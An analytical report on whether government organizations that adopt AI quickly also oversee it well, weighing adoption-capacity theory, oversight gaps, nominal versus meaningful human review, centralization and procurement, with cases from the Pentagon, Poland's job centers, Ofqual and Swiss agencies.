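# Whether government organizations that adopt AI fast can also oversee it

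## What it takes to adopt AI and what it takes to oversee it

Government bodies use artificial intelligence (AI), and simpler automated systems, to sort unemployed people into categories of assistance, estimate whether a suspect will offend again, and identify objects in drone footage. Some adopt such systems much faster than others, and accounts of the fast adopters tend to credit centralized authority, quick procurement and tolerance for risk. These traits may also affect how well people can oversee the AI once it is running, though it is not obvious whether they help or hurt. Finding out where a system goes wrong, and having the standing to correct it, takes different people, skills and incentives from buying and fielding it. An organization may therefore be good at adopting AI and bad at overseeing it.

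The US Department of Defense is a current example. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a January 2026 strategy that required the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, within 30 days of their release. Eight months earlier, Secretary Pete Hegseth had roughly halved the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office tests systems independently of the people who buy or field them. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. Congress authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee for the department's AI, but by August 2026 none of the three existed, though all their deadlines had passed.

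So the push to adopt AI grew while the means to check it shrank, though the sequence alone does not show that one caused the other. Setting a deadline does not guarantee adoption, and the department also missed its July date for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

Plumb and Horowitz (2025), both former senior officials of the department, argue in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that setting faster adoption against responsible use is a "false dichotomy", and they point to guardrails the department already has. Plumb used to run the department's AI office, and so knows the guardrails firsthand and has some stake in their reputation. It is hard to tell whether adoption and oversight can share staff, data and tools while "fast" and "responsible" are loosely defined, but researchers have developed more exact terms for both.

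### Adoption capacity

The first term comes from the study of armed forces. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and Plumb's co-author above, developed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some states and armed groups take up a new way of fighting while others do not, and how the difference shifts the balance of power. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz's 2010 book on the theory, an adopter needs money to buy or build the technology and the organizational capacity to change its recruiting, training and operations to suit. The book's cases include the all-big-gun battleship, the aircraft carrier, nuclear weapons and suicide terrorism. Expensive innovations favor rich states, but those states often struggle with innovations that demand an upheaval in doctrine and organization, which lets smaller, nimbler actors gain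 on them.

Horowitz's later article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), breaks down the two requirements. The financial requirement depends on the unit cost of the hardware and on whether the technology has a commercial market, because commercial demand makes a technology spread faster. The organizational requirement depends on how much the innovation disrupts what the organization sees as its main task, and on whether it threatens the status of an elite, such as the fighter pilots in an air force. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and had the money for it. But it was the best in the world at using battleships, and it saw the carrier mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used the carrier as a mobile airfield.

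AI applications also vary in how easy they are to adopt. According to Horowitz, Project Maven, a US military program to automate the analysis of drone video, was comparatively easy to adopt because it did not change high-status jobs or the general running of the services. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, would have disrupted both, and the military did not fund its production.

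Horowitz built the theory for major military innovations and says that it needs adapting before it fits AI, which is closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a weapon. Organizational capacity is also hard to measure without circular reasoning, because often the only sign that an organization can adopt something is that it has already done so. Horowitz concedes this about arguments based on an organization's culture. Critics on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF object that Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups as a stand-in for their flexibility, and they propose size instead. Anyone who calls a government agency a capable adopter likewise needs evidence other than the adoption itself.

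A government body's adoption capacity is its ability to buy or build a technology and to change its staff, training and routines to use it. This definition leaves out whether the body uses the technology well, because including that would make capable adopters capable overseers by definition and settle this report's question in advance. Adoption capacity and oversight capacity may still overlap. Horowitz, for example, expects that leading militaries will need trained people to check the quality and reliability of AI applications.

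### Oversight capacity, oversight demand and the gap between demand and practice

The terms for the other side come from a different setting. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, wrote about companies that use AI to carry out AI research and development. In their account an actor has oversight of that process to the extent that the actor understands it and exercises informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI output for errors. Oversight capacity is the ability to do this, and it consists of expertise together with resources such as staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight demand is the amount of oversight that the process needs. What matters in the end is the oversight gap:

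*oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight actually carried out*

The formula does not include capacity, which limits how much oversight an organization can carry out. An organization may do much less than it could, because checking costs money or because nobody bothers. For example, an agency with a skilled audit team still has a gap if the team never looks at the new system.

For government, the definition of capacity needs to include authority explicitly. Managers at a company can usually stop their own project, but a caseworker, inspector or outside auditor may understand exactly what is wrong with a public system and have no power to change it.

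Adoption affects several of these quantities at once. Demand rises with the volume of output, the error rate and the stakes of each decision, and it falls if the AI makes fewer mistakes than the people who did the work before. Capacity can rise or fall. Chan and colleagues note that AI can free staff hours for checking, leave detailed logs for auditors and supply automated monitoring tools. It can also lead an employer to keep fewer people, and those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge that lets them notice errors. The paper lists these as possibilities and proposes ways to measure them, but it does not measure the gap anywhere.

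Demand for oversight is hard to measure. Chan and colleagues consider only changes in demand. They decline to say how much oversight is enough, because people differ over how much cost and delay they will accept for it. The disagreement is likely to be wider in government, where a claimant who stands to lose a benefit and a minister who answers for the backlog are unlikely to choose the same level. Still, if an agency triples the number of equally risky decisions it makes with AI and its staff do no more checking than before, its oversight gap has grown, whatever the right level was at the start.

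### Meaningful and nominal oversight

The formula counts oversight that people carry out, which a signature on a form does not prove. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the decisions, and otherwise a formality or "symbolic gesture" (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). In this report, "nominal oversight" means the second kind, a review step that exists on paper and rarely changes an outcome, even a wrong one.

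There is broad agreement on what meaningful oversight requires. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide the work into monitoring and intervening. To monitor a system, people must receive the relevant signs of trouble in time, notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need permission, skill, the willingness to act, and an available action that is worth the time and effort. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act, as summarized in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), set similar requirements. Overseers of a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The organization that uses the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority.

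Each condition can fail while the others hold. In 2020, Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardize grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had access to outside experts, but they lacked authority. The EDPS recounts that the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how it applied the algorithm, and that Ofqual met the Royal Statistical Society's offer of help with non-disclosure agreements.

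Elsewhere, reviewers have the authority but do not use it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked at employers that use algorithms to score job applicants. Most told it that their hiring managers made the decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who was told in training to review every score. The manager read the applications that the tool had marked green, but only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO looked at employers in general, not government offices, but staff in a benefits office with a long queue are in a similar position.

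Frequent agreement with an AI tool is little evidence that oversight is only nominal, since reviewers should agree with a tool that is usually right. To help outsiders tell the difference, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing how often reviewers override the tool with how often it is known to be wrong. Suppose a tool errs in 5 cases out of 100 and reviewers change 1 case in 500. Even if every change is a correction, they have caught only one error in 25. A low override rate can therefore reveal weak oversight, but a rate that matches the error rate doesn't prove that oversight is good, because reviewers who change 5 cases in 100 may be changing the wrong five. For this reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) would combine correction rates with a close reading of individual cases. The comparison also requires someone to have measured the error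 rate, which is itself part of oversight and which many reviewers are in no position to do.

### Who does the overseeing

Sources disagree about whether an overseer has to look at every decision. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says that a person must assess each decision before it takes effect, and that occasional spot checks are not enough. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view: an overseer is someone who is prepared and able to step in when necessary, and a person who approves every case without exercising judgment does not count. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sources have different tasks in mind. The ICO is settling when the law should treat a decision about a person as automated. Someone can also oversee a whole system by watching its error rates and shutting it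 down when they rise, without reviewing individual cases.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight covers single outputs, systemic oversight corrects the system itself, and compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. For a government body, it helps to distinguish four levels of oversight: the person who reviews an output, the program manager who can change or suspend the system, the independent tester or auditor, and the legislature or court.

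From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centers used a scoring program, much simpler than present-day AI, that assigned every unemployed person to one of three profiles using 24 pieces of data. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. Clerks had the final say, but Jędrzej Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by the German research institute HIIG, that many treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker. Others used the score as one part of a wider diagnosis or adjusted it to what the client hoped for. A later study of the same system, *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), attributes how clerks oversaw the program to policy, organization, professional norms and the technology itself, not only to a mental habit of trusting machines.

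Clerks could not fix some faults. Parts of the software did not match the law, including the rules for changing a profile, and only the ministry responsible for the system could correct them. Two outside bodies, the data protection authority and the national ombudsman, objected, and the ombudsman took the matter to the Constitutional Tribunal. The government withdrew the system after the tribunal found, on procedural grounds, that it breached data protection standards. Correcting everyone's profile took about five years, although a clerk could have corrected one person's the same day.

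Oversight can therefore be strong at one level and weak at another. An agency may have attentive caseworkers but no independent testing, or capable auditors whose reports arrive after the harm. A trait that strengthens oversight at one level may also weaken it at another. Military uses of AI lack one of the channels that worked in Poland, because people misidentified by a targeting system have no chance to appeal.

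### Forty reviewers

AI adoption can outpace oversight without anyone deciding that it should. In a hypothetical benefits agency, 40 people each spend 360 minutes a day reviewing an AI tool's recommendations, for a total of 14,400 minutes. At 2,400 cases a day, they have 6 minutes per case, which the agency has found is enough to open the file and compare it with the recommendation. The agency then extends the tool to more benefits, and the volume rises to 10,000 cases a day, which leaves about 86 seconds per case. Keeping the 6 minutes would take 167 reviewers, 127 more than the agency has.

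The reviewers have the same skills and powers as before, so their oversight capacity has not changed, but the demand for oversight has grown. If the tool errs in 2 percent of cases, reviewers used to have 48 wrong recommendations to find each day and now have 200.

Without hiring more reviewers, the agency could try to make checking quicker, with clearer displays or a second program that looks for inconsistencies. For the current staff to check all 10,000 cases a day properly, these aids would have to cut the time per check by 76 percent. The agency could instead keep spending 6 minutes on each case it reviews and review only 2,400 of them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. Reviewing a well-chosen 2,400 might catch more errors than spending 86 seconds on every case,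 but a poor selection would leave most of the errors in the 7,600 decisions a day that no one reviews. Under the ICO's draft guidance, those 7,600 decisions would have no meaningful human involvement. Finally, the agency could let a queue build up, which would make claimants wait longer.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds the capacity to review. This assumes that review capacity grows slowly, which fits most government offices, and that people can easily add material, which fits a benefits agency less well because the number of claimants is limited. Calculating the time available per review also doesn't show how many errors reviewers would miss at 86 seconds, or even at 6 minutes. Measuring that requires experiments on reviewers.

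The three traits affect different parts of this calculation. Centralization is the concentration of decisions, expertise, purchasing or information in one office. It affects who can set the number of cases and who can move reviewers to where the cases are. Procurement agility is the ability to contract for, receive and replace technology quickly. It affects how suddenly the 2,400 cases become 10,000 and how soon the agency can get rid of a tool that errs too often. Risk tolerance is the willingness to act before anyone knows whether a system works or what harm it may do. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) wants more of it in the US military, though it would modernize testing and oversight rather than eliminate them.

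## The argument that one capacity supplies the other

It is easiest to ask for both faster fielding and well-staffed oversight if an organization that is good at adopting AI is, for the same reasons, good at overseeing it. Set out in premises, the argument for that view runs:

1. Adoption and oversight draw on the same inputs: technical staff, data, computing power and the attention of leaders.
2. An organization that has these inputs will spend enough of them on oversight.
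3. Oversight then grows at least as fast as the demand for it.

Therefore, organizations that adopt AI fast also oversee it well.

Plumb and Horowitz make a weaker claim than this one when they call the choice between speed and responsible use a false dichotomy. They hold that the Pentagon can have both, not that achieving one produces the other.

The argument has two problems as it stands. Its premises are about organizations that have staff, data and computing power, but its conclusion is about organizations that adopt fast, so it must also assume that fast adopters have those things. The phrase "at least as fast" is also ambiguous, because oversight can grow at the same percentage rate as the need for it while the gap between them widens. Suppose an agency's AI requires 100 hours of checking a week and its staff do 60, leaving a gap of 40 hours. If both figures double, the gap grows to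 80 hours. To hold it at 40 when the requirement doubles to 200 hours, the staff would have to do 160. Even then, the agency would not be overseeing its AI well, because it would still have the original gap.

### Whether adoption and oversight use the same inputs

After 2019, research grew quickly on why some public bodies adopt AI and others do not. *AI adoption and diffusion in public administration* (Madan and Ashok, 2023) reviewed 73 publications on the question. Adoption depends on digital infrastructure, usable data, staff who know something about AI, leadership, and a culture that allows experiments. Bureaucratic inertia slows it, while politicians, peer agencies, citizens and vendors add pressure from outside. Absorptive capacity, the ability to take in outside knowledge and use it, matters throughout and depends heavily on what an organization learned from earlier digitization projects.

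Much of this would also help an overseer, and data are the clearest case. In Universiteit Leiden's interview *Friso Selten* (2023), Selten, who studies AI in public organizations, says that people in these organizations often don't know where data are, which data they may use or how good the data are. An office in that position will struggle both to build a model and to work out why a model goes wrong. Xavier (2026) also argues in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that AI governance depends on mature data governance, though the article synthesizes other work and adds no new data.

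Research on responsible use gives a similar list. Peters's *Responsible implementation of AI in government* reviewed 24 studies, nearly all of civilian government, for what helps or hinders such use. Cultural resistance was the most common barrier (18 studies), followed by a lack of technical and ethical skills (17). Legal constraints (14) and poor data (11) were also common. The main aids were institutional support, strategic alignment and dedicated funding. An official who wanted to speed up adoption could use the same list, apart from the legal constraints and the ethical skills.

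The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the two lists partly come from the same research. Peters's 24 studies include Madan and Ashok's review, and several of the others are about AI adoption in general. That research also contains little measurement. Of Madan and Ashok's 73 publications, only 7 were quantitative studies, while 42 were conceptual papers or literature reviews. The shared list shows what scholars expect to matter. They may well be right, but nobody has measured how much an extra data engineer adds to each capacity.

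Neither list includes the authority to stop a system, or independence from the people who bought it. An agency can hire many engineers and still have nobody free to report that the director's favorite project doesn't work. The OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*, guidance from an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists skills, data, infrastructure and procurement as "enablers" of AI, and oversight and risk management among the "guardrails". It also notes that governments often adopt AI piecemeal, without robust arrangements for governing it. This should be uncommon if the enablers reliably produced the guardrails.

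Technical skill also comes in more than one kind. *Organising public sector AI adoption* (Selten and Klievink, 2024) found that public organizations either put their data scientists in a separate department or place them inside the operational departments. Separation builds technical expertise, while integration makes the AI fit the organization's main work better. Overseers need some technical expertise and some knowledge of that work. It takes a data scientist to tell that a model's accuracy has slipped, but it may take a caseworker to see that a recommendation makes no sense for a seasonal farmworker. An arrangement that suits adoption can therefore leave overseers without one of the kinds of knowledge they need.

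### Whether fast adopters have the inputs

Some organizations adopt AI without much in-house expertise. *Exploring artificial intelligence adoption in public organizations* (Neumann, Guirguis and Steiner, 2024) compared eight Swiss public organizations at three stages of experience. Four were beginners, and three of those had introduced chatbots or similar conversational tools, relying on outside partners for the skills they lacked. Motivated staff, a workable project structure and a good partner mattered most to the beginners. Budgets, employees and top management support became important for the two organizations at the middle stage, which used AI for more central tasks and did more of the work themselves.

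So a beginner can hire the help it needs to adopt a simple system. It could in principle hire outside oversight too, for example from an independent auditor, but the partner that built the chatbot is badly placed to provide it. In three of the four beginner cases, the partner worked under a commissioned mandate, and Neumann and colleagues warn that such partners may care more about payment than about the outcome.

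Orders from above can also speed adoption. *From Antecedents to Outcomes*, a review of research on AI in public organizations, lists policy directives among the drivers, and Madan and Ashok report that mandates and political signals push agencies toward AI. The Pentagon's 30-day rule for frontier models is an order of this kind. Meeting such a deadline shows that an agency can follow orders, and perhaps that it can sign contracts quickly, but it doesn't show that the agency has staff who understand the model.

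Expertise can make some oversight harder. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap" in American government since 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railroads. Governing a complicated technology takes experts, but the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for courts, Congress and the public to follow what it does. The paper quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" during deliberations over a technical pollution case.

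The same specialists can therefore strengthen an agency's internal oversight and weaken oversight from outside. Caputo thinks AI might solve this problem by explaining technical material to judges and legislators at low cost, but presents this as something governments would have to build, since adoption alone would not provide it.

This work supports a modest version of the first premise. Adoption and oversight use the same data, infrastructure and some of the same skills, but oversight also requires authority and independence that adoption does not provide. An organization can also adopt AI quickly by relying on outside expertise or because it was ordered to.

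### Whether organizations spend enough on oversight

An engineer who can build a fraud-detection model can usually test one as well, so the two jobs compete for the same people, and public bodies have few of them. Between 2017 and 2023, AI jobs rose from 0.5 to 2 percent of private-sector job postings in the United States, but stayed at about 0.25 percent of public-sector ones. A Swiss interviewee told Neumann and colleagues that the organization had already assigned most of its IT resources for years ahead to digitizing its core processes. That left little for AI projects, and presumably less for checking them. In a European Commission survey of 576 public managers in seven countries, which the OECD cites, respondents were generally dissatisfied with the incentives and money available for AI, so they are unlikely to have resources to spare for oversight.

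A shortage of staff need not ruin oversight by itself, since a manager could divide a small staff sensibly between adopting AI and overseeing it. But the two jobs are rewarded differently. A new system has a launch date, and the agency can count the hours it saves. If a tester stops a faulty system before launch, the agency sees only a delay, and the people the system would have harmed never find out. When harm does occur, much of it falls on benefit claimants or suspects rather than on the office that chose the system.

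An organization in this position can be tempted to settle for nominal oversight, which takes the fewest resources. Peters argues that much responsible-AI governance is symbolic, and that organizations set up its formal structures to look legitimate. Of the 24 studies, eight discussed standards, four ethics boards, two impact assessments and two audits, and the other eight named no concrete mechanism. These figures count what scholars wrote about. Peters did not examine how thoroughly any government had put its mechanisms into practice, so the researchers may have left out some mechanisms that existed.

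The Swiss interviews leave a similar doubt. None of the people Neumann and colleagues interviewed raised ethics in the unstructured parts, which surprised the researchers. But the interviews were about adopting AI, and someone can test a system carefully without using the word "ethics".

A US Army program shows more directly how an organization can have the knowledge it needs and not use it. Steckler (2026) describes the program in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, drawing on years as an Army aviation officer. In 2014 the Army began pairing its Apache attack helicopters with the Shadow, an aging reconnaissance drone. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the Apaches could handle, and some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. The Army kept the program going until 2025. Steckler blames a culture that promoted people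 who reported success, and a lack of channels for junior leaders to report problems. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Shadow was a remotely operated drone and not an AI system, but officers who report on AI are promoted under the same system.

Steckler also writes that military promotions reward the avoidance of failure. Oversight requires looking for failure, so this incentive may damage oversight as well as adoption. An officer can avoid a visible failure by turning down a new system, which slows adoption, or by accepting it and keeping quiet about how badly it works, which weakens oversight.

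The premise still has some support. Public bodies answer to courts, legislatures and the press, and a scandal can end careers, which gives leaders a reason to pay for checks. But Madan and Ashok describe a "fishbowl effect", in which constant attention from journalists and opposition parties pushes agencies to copy their peers' successes, which increases adoption. Whether that attention also leads to more checking probably depends on how likely outsiders are to discover a fault.

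Dedicated funding is a stronger reason for hope, because managers can't spend a budget reserved for oversight on anything else. Several federal agencies seem to lack such funding, since in 2024 they named funding, especially for AI governance, as an obstacle. But if oversight needs its own protected budget, the resources that allow an agency to adopt AI are not enough to secure oversight.

### Whether oversight keeps up with demand

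An organization that reserves a fair share of its staff for oversight can still fall behind, because systems need monitoring long after they are built. Suppose a government software office has 20 engineers and keeps 16 on building and 4 on oversight. Two engineers take a year to build a system, so the office adds 8 systems a year. Monitoring each system then takes a quarter of one engineer's time for as long as it runs. Monitoring therefore requires 2 engineers at the end of the first year, 4 at the end of the second and 6 at the end of the third, which is 2 more than the office has assigned to oversight.

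The office could move builders over to monitoring, hire more people or retire old systems. Moving builders would slow adoption, so an office that wants to stay fast has a reason not to. If AI coding tools halved the time it takes to build a system, the office would hit its limit after one year instead of two. If the tools also halved monitoring time, it would again take two years. The effect of AI therefore depends on whether it speeds up checking as much as it speeds up the work that people have to check.

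Steckler gives military figures for how fast the work can grow. According to an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, computer vision raised the number of targets the US military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000. Adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, to the Maven targeting system raised it to 5,000. If the same reviewers worked the same hours, this increase of at least fiftyfold would cut the time available per target by at least 98 percent.

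These numbers are for processing, not strikes. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war in Iran, or about 340 a day, so the demand for careful review of strikes probably rose much less than fiftyfold. Steckler does not say how many people review targets or how long they spend, and nobody can calculate the oversight gap without that information.

Independent testing shrank in the meantime. According to Steckler, the May 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's testing office removed nearly 74 percent of its staff and 80 percent of its budget. Kane and Chaudhry give a much lower figure for the staff cuts. The office does not review individual targets, and Steckler does not connect its losses to the growth in targeting. Still, if heavier use of AI automatically brought more oversight, an office that tests new weapons would be an obvious place to see it.

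Caputo offers the best reply in defense of the premise. Under Caputo's proposal, courts would defer to an agency that has properly audited its AI, and one audit could cover many decisions. The work of oversight would then grow more slowly than the number of decisions. If a thorough audit takes 1,000 hours, that is 6 minutes per decision when the system makes 10,000 decisions and 36 seconds when it makes 100,000.

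The saving is real for faults that affect many cases in the same way, such as a model that misreads a common type of pay slip. An audit does much less for a claimant with an unusual history, because somebody still has to open that file. Audits also go out of date. Caputo's own plan requires new procedures when an agency materially changes a model, so an agency that adopts each new frontier model within a month of release would have to repeat at least part of its audit for almost every release. The cost of auditing would then rise with the number of systems and versions in use, and a fast adopter has many of both.

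So oversight can keep up with demand when an organization has a few stable systems and most of their errors follow a pattern. The premise is least plausible for an organization that keeps adding and replacing systems whose errors depend on the details of each case.

### Whether wide adoption depends on oversight

Another argument is that good oversight leads to adoption. People use tools they trust, and they have more reason to trust a tool if someone has tested it, explained its limits and can correct it when it fails. If an organization neglects oversight, its AI will therefore go unused. Adoption that is both fast and lasting would then be a sign of good oversight.

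Steckler's paper gives the example of a warship captain who put off installing an AI-based software update in 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen. A defense official told Steckler that the captain was uncertain about using the system in combat. Steckler attributes the delay to a lack of doctrine and training, which left the crew with little reason to trust the software.

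Doctrine and training overlap with oversight, since nobody can supervise a system without knowing what it is for and where it fails, but they are not the same thing. The story can also be read as a case of oversight slowing adoption, because the captain had the authority to refuse a system and used it, which is what meaningful oversight requires. It is a single secondhand account, and Steckler does not report whether the update worked properly, so the delay may have deprived the ship of a useful tool or protected it from a dangerous one.

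Evidence from civilian offices is consistent with Steckler's explanation. Some of Neumann and colleagues' interviewees said that employees resisted AI because they could not understand it. When an AI ranked workers' tasks by priority, for example, the workers wanted to know how. Several interviewees also complained that Swiss digital law is open to interpretation, which makes it hard to know whether a project complies. The OECD suggests that central guidance can reduce this kind of caution because teams no longer have to interpret the law themselves. Clear rules may therefore both speed up adoption and improve oversight.

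The trust argument applies only where people can refuse. A warship captain could delay an update, but the clerks in Poland's job centers had to use the profiling program whether they trusted it or not. The more an organization relies on orders to adopt AI quickly, the less its speed of adoption shows about whether people trust the system.

Trust can also come from things other than oversight. An ethics board that never meets may reassure staff as well as an active one if they don't know it is inactive. Soldiers can learn to trust equipment by using it. Ukraine has cut its approval process for drones and other unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and a soldier told Steckler that when something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." This is a crude form of oversight by users. It suits cheap drones that fail in plain view, but it would suit a benefits algorithm poorly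 because a wrongly rejected claim looks much like a correctly rejected one.

Too much trust makes automation bias more likely just as people are using the tool more. Good testing can justify a reviewer's trust but cannot ensure that the reviewer stays alert afterward.

### Whether slow adopters do any better

Supporters of faster AI adoption in the US government argue that slow agencies oversee AI badly too. An agency that uses little AI employs few people who understand it, so it cannot judge a vendor's claims or compare products, and it may not understand the AI in the industries it regulates. Pressure to automate also builds until a crisis or a change of leadership forces the agency to adopt AI in a hurry. By then the systems are more powerful, there may be fewer suppliers to bargain with, and there is less time for testing.

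*Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 report on US federal agencies by Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, supports the point about expertise. They found that agencies' own technologists had built just over half of the AI uses they examined. They argued that in-house expertise produces tools that fit an agency's work better and are more likely to be lawful and accountable. The report came out before agencies began buying large language models, which almost none of them could build. In-house expertise is now more about choosing, configuring and testing other people's models, and an agency without it depends on the seller to describe the product's faults.

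The argument shows that adopting AI slowly doesn't guarantee good oversight, but not that adopting it quickly provides any. Expertise helps in each step, and an agency can hire people to test and audit AI before it uses much of it. Supporters could answer that specialists won't join an agency where they have nothing to work on, and that people learn how a system fails by running one. The Swiss cases fit this answer, since the more experienced organizations did more of the work themselves. But Neumann and colleagues compared different organizations rather than following the same ones over time. Their two most experienced cases were large state-owned enterprises that operate partly in commercial markets and may have started with more money and skill than the rest.

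Recent American experience also counts against the idea that adoption brings expertise. Caputo observes that the federal government is reducing its expert workforce just as it adopts AI. According to Steckler, the Pentagon lost about 8 percent of its civilian staff in the 2025 workforce reductions, along with knowledge in several specialties.

The warning about rushed adoption is more persuasive, though it supports starting early, not necessarily moving fast. An agency that introduces 24 systems over three years ends up with as much to monitor as one that introduces them all in the last six months, but it has had time to train people and learn from its early mistakes. Supporters of faster adoption generally want the steadier pace. An order to deploy every new model within a month is closer to the rush they warn about.

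### What each position predicts

The positions disagree about things that one could observe.

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption supplies oversight | When an agency speeds up adoption, checking grows by as much as the demand for it, with no separate order or budget | Testing staff, audits or review time stand still or shrink as AI use grows |
| Adoption competes with oversight | With staff and money fixed, each system gets less checking as adoption speeds up, unless the oversight budget is protected | Fast adopters without a protected budget check each system as thoroughly as before |
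| Adoption depends on oversight | People who are free to refuse a system use it more when someone has tested it and explained its limits | Untested systems spread just as widely, or empty assurances work as well as tests |
| Slow adopters lack expertise | Slow agencies have fewer specialists and miss more faults in the AI they buy | Slow agencies catch faults as often as fast ones |

Comparing fast agencies with slow ones would not show whether one capacity supplies the other, because money and talent help with both. A well-funded department will tend to have more AI and more auditors than a poor one, even if adoption and oversight compete for staff within each. Following a single agency as it speeds up, or comparing agencies with similar staff and budgets, would be more informative. Researchers would also have to measure how much checking an agency does relative to how much it needs, because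 a count of policies and boards would include symbolic ones, and a rich department with more auditors than any of its peers can still check each of its systems less carefully every year.

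## Centralized authority

An agency can act faster on AI when one office makes the decisions than when a dozen departments have to agree. Whether the agency also oversees its AI better depends on what that office controls. The office may choose which systems to deploy, handle purchasing, employ the experts, or keep track of the systems in use. An agency can centralize any one of these functions without the others.

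### Decisions, experts, purchasing and information

Centralizing deployment decisions speeds up adoption because fewer people can say no. It can also help oversight because one test can cover every office that uses the tool. Suppose a benefits agency has 20 regional offices that each handle 5,000 claims a year, and thoroughly testing a claims tool takes 500 hours. Testing a different tool for each office would take 10,000 hours, while testing a single tool chosen by headquarters would take 500 hours and cover all 100,000 claims.

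The drawback of choosing centrally is that a fault missed in testing reaches every office. Suppose one tool in 20 has a serious fault that testing doesn't reveal. If the 20 offices choose separately, about one of them will have a faulty tool, and its rejection rate may stand out from the others. If headquarters chooses, there is a 5 percent chance that a fault affects all 100,000 claims, and no office has a different tool to compare against. The expected number of affected claims is 5,000 either way, but a fault that gets through the central test affects 20 times as many claims and is harder to notice.

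A central authority can also stop a system everywhere at once. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove the Chinese AI model DeepSeek immediately. The department was worried about malware and about data going to servers in China, and a central security office is well placed to detect such dangers. But if a tool misjudges seasonal workers' claims, the harm happens in local offices, and headquarters will stop the tool only if someone in those offices reports the problem and headquarters takes the report seriously.

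The argument for centralizing expertise is that public bodies have few specialists. A shared team can help set up and check AI systems in an office that could never hire its own data scientist. However, Selten and Klievink found that specialists in a separate department fit the AI less well to the organization's main work. Headquarters also has to know who its specialists are. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon's AI office set a timeline for fully identifying the department's AI workforce. The recommendation was still open in September 2025, and the department had said that it needed more money to carry it out in full.

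A central buyer can save time by negotiating once for everyone, and can put the same safeguards into every contract. Buying for the whole government also brings much more leverage to demand test results from a large vendor than a small agency has. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying, issued contract rules for AI in October 2026 that took effect before formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). But if the standard contract leaves out a right to test, every agency goes without one, so a central buyer needs to learn from earlier purchases. Officials at four agencies, including the GSA and the Defense Department, told GAO that their policies did not require them to collect such lessons.

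Centralizing information has the fewest drawbacks for oversight. Auditors can't examine a system that nobody has listed, and a list may show a department that another one already has the tool it wants. In its latest AI directive, Homeland Security tells its offices to share their code and models across the government. In Wilkinson's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomes the possible gain in transparency. But he warns that an office may reuse a model for a different mission from the one it was reviewed for, where the original privacy analysis no longer holds.

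Information that only the central authority has doesn't help courts, legislators or the public. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, did not meet even the minimal standards the Trump administration had set for disclosing their use of AI.

### Central guidance at the Pentagon

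The Pentagon has centralized its guidance on AI under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO). The CDAO writes the policy for Responsible AI, the department's term for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The armed services and defense agencies, which the department calls components, have to carry out the policy and find the staff and money themselves. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, describes how this arrangement has worked.

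In 2022 the department drew up a plan with 64 lines of effort for putting Responsible AI into practice. By April 2026 it had completed about 55 percent of the plan, with 29 lines of effort still incomplete. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the department's own goals of 56 percent by fiscal year 2024, 76 percent by 2025 and 84 percent by 2026. Even finishing the plan would not have proved much, because the AI office counted completed tasks and did not measure how far the department had adopted Responsible AI in practice.

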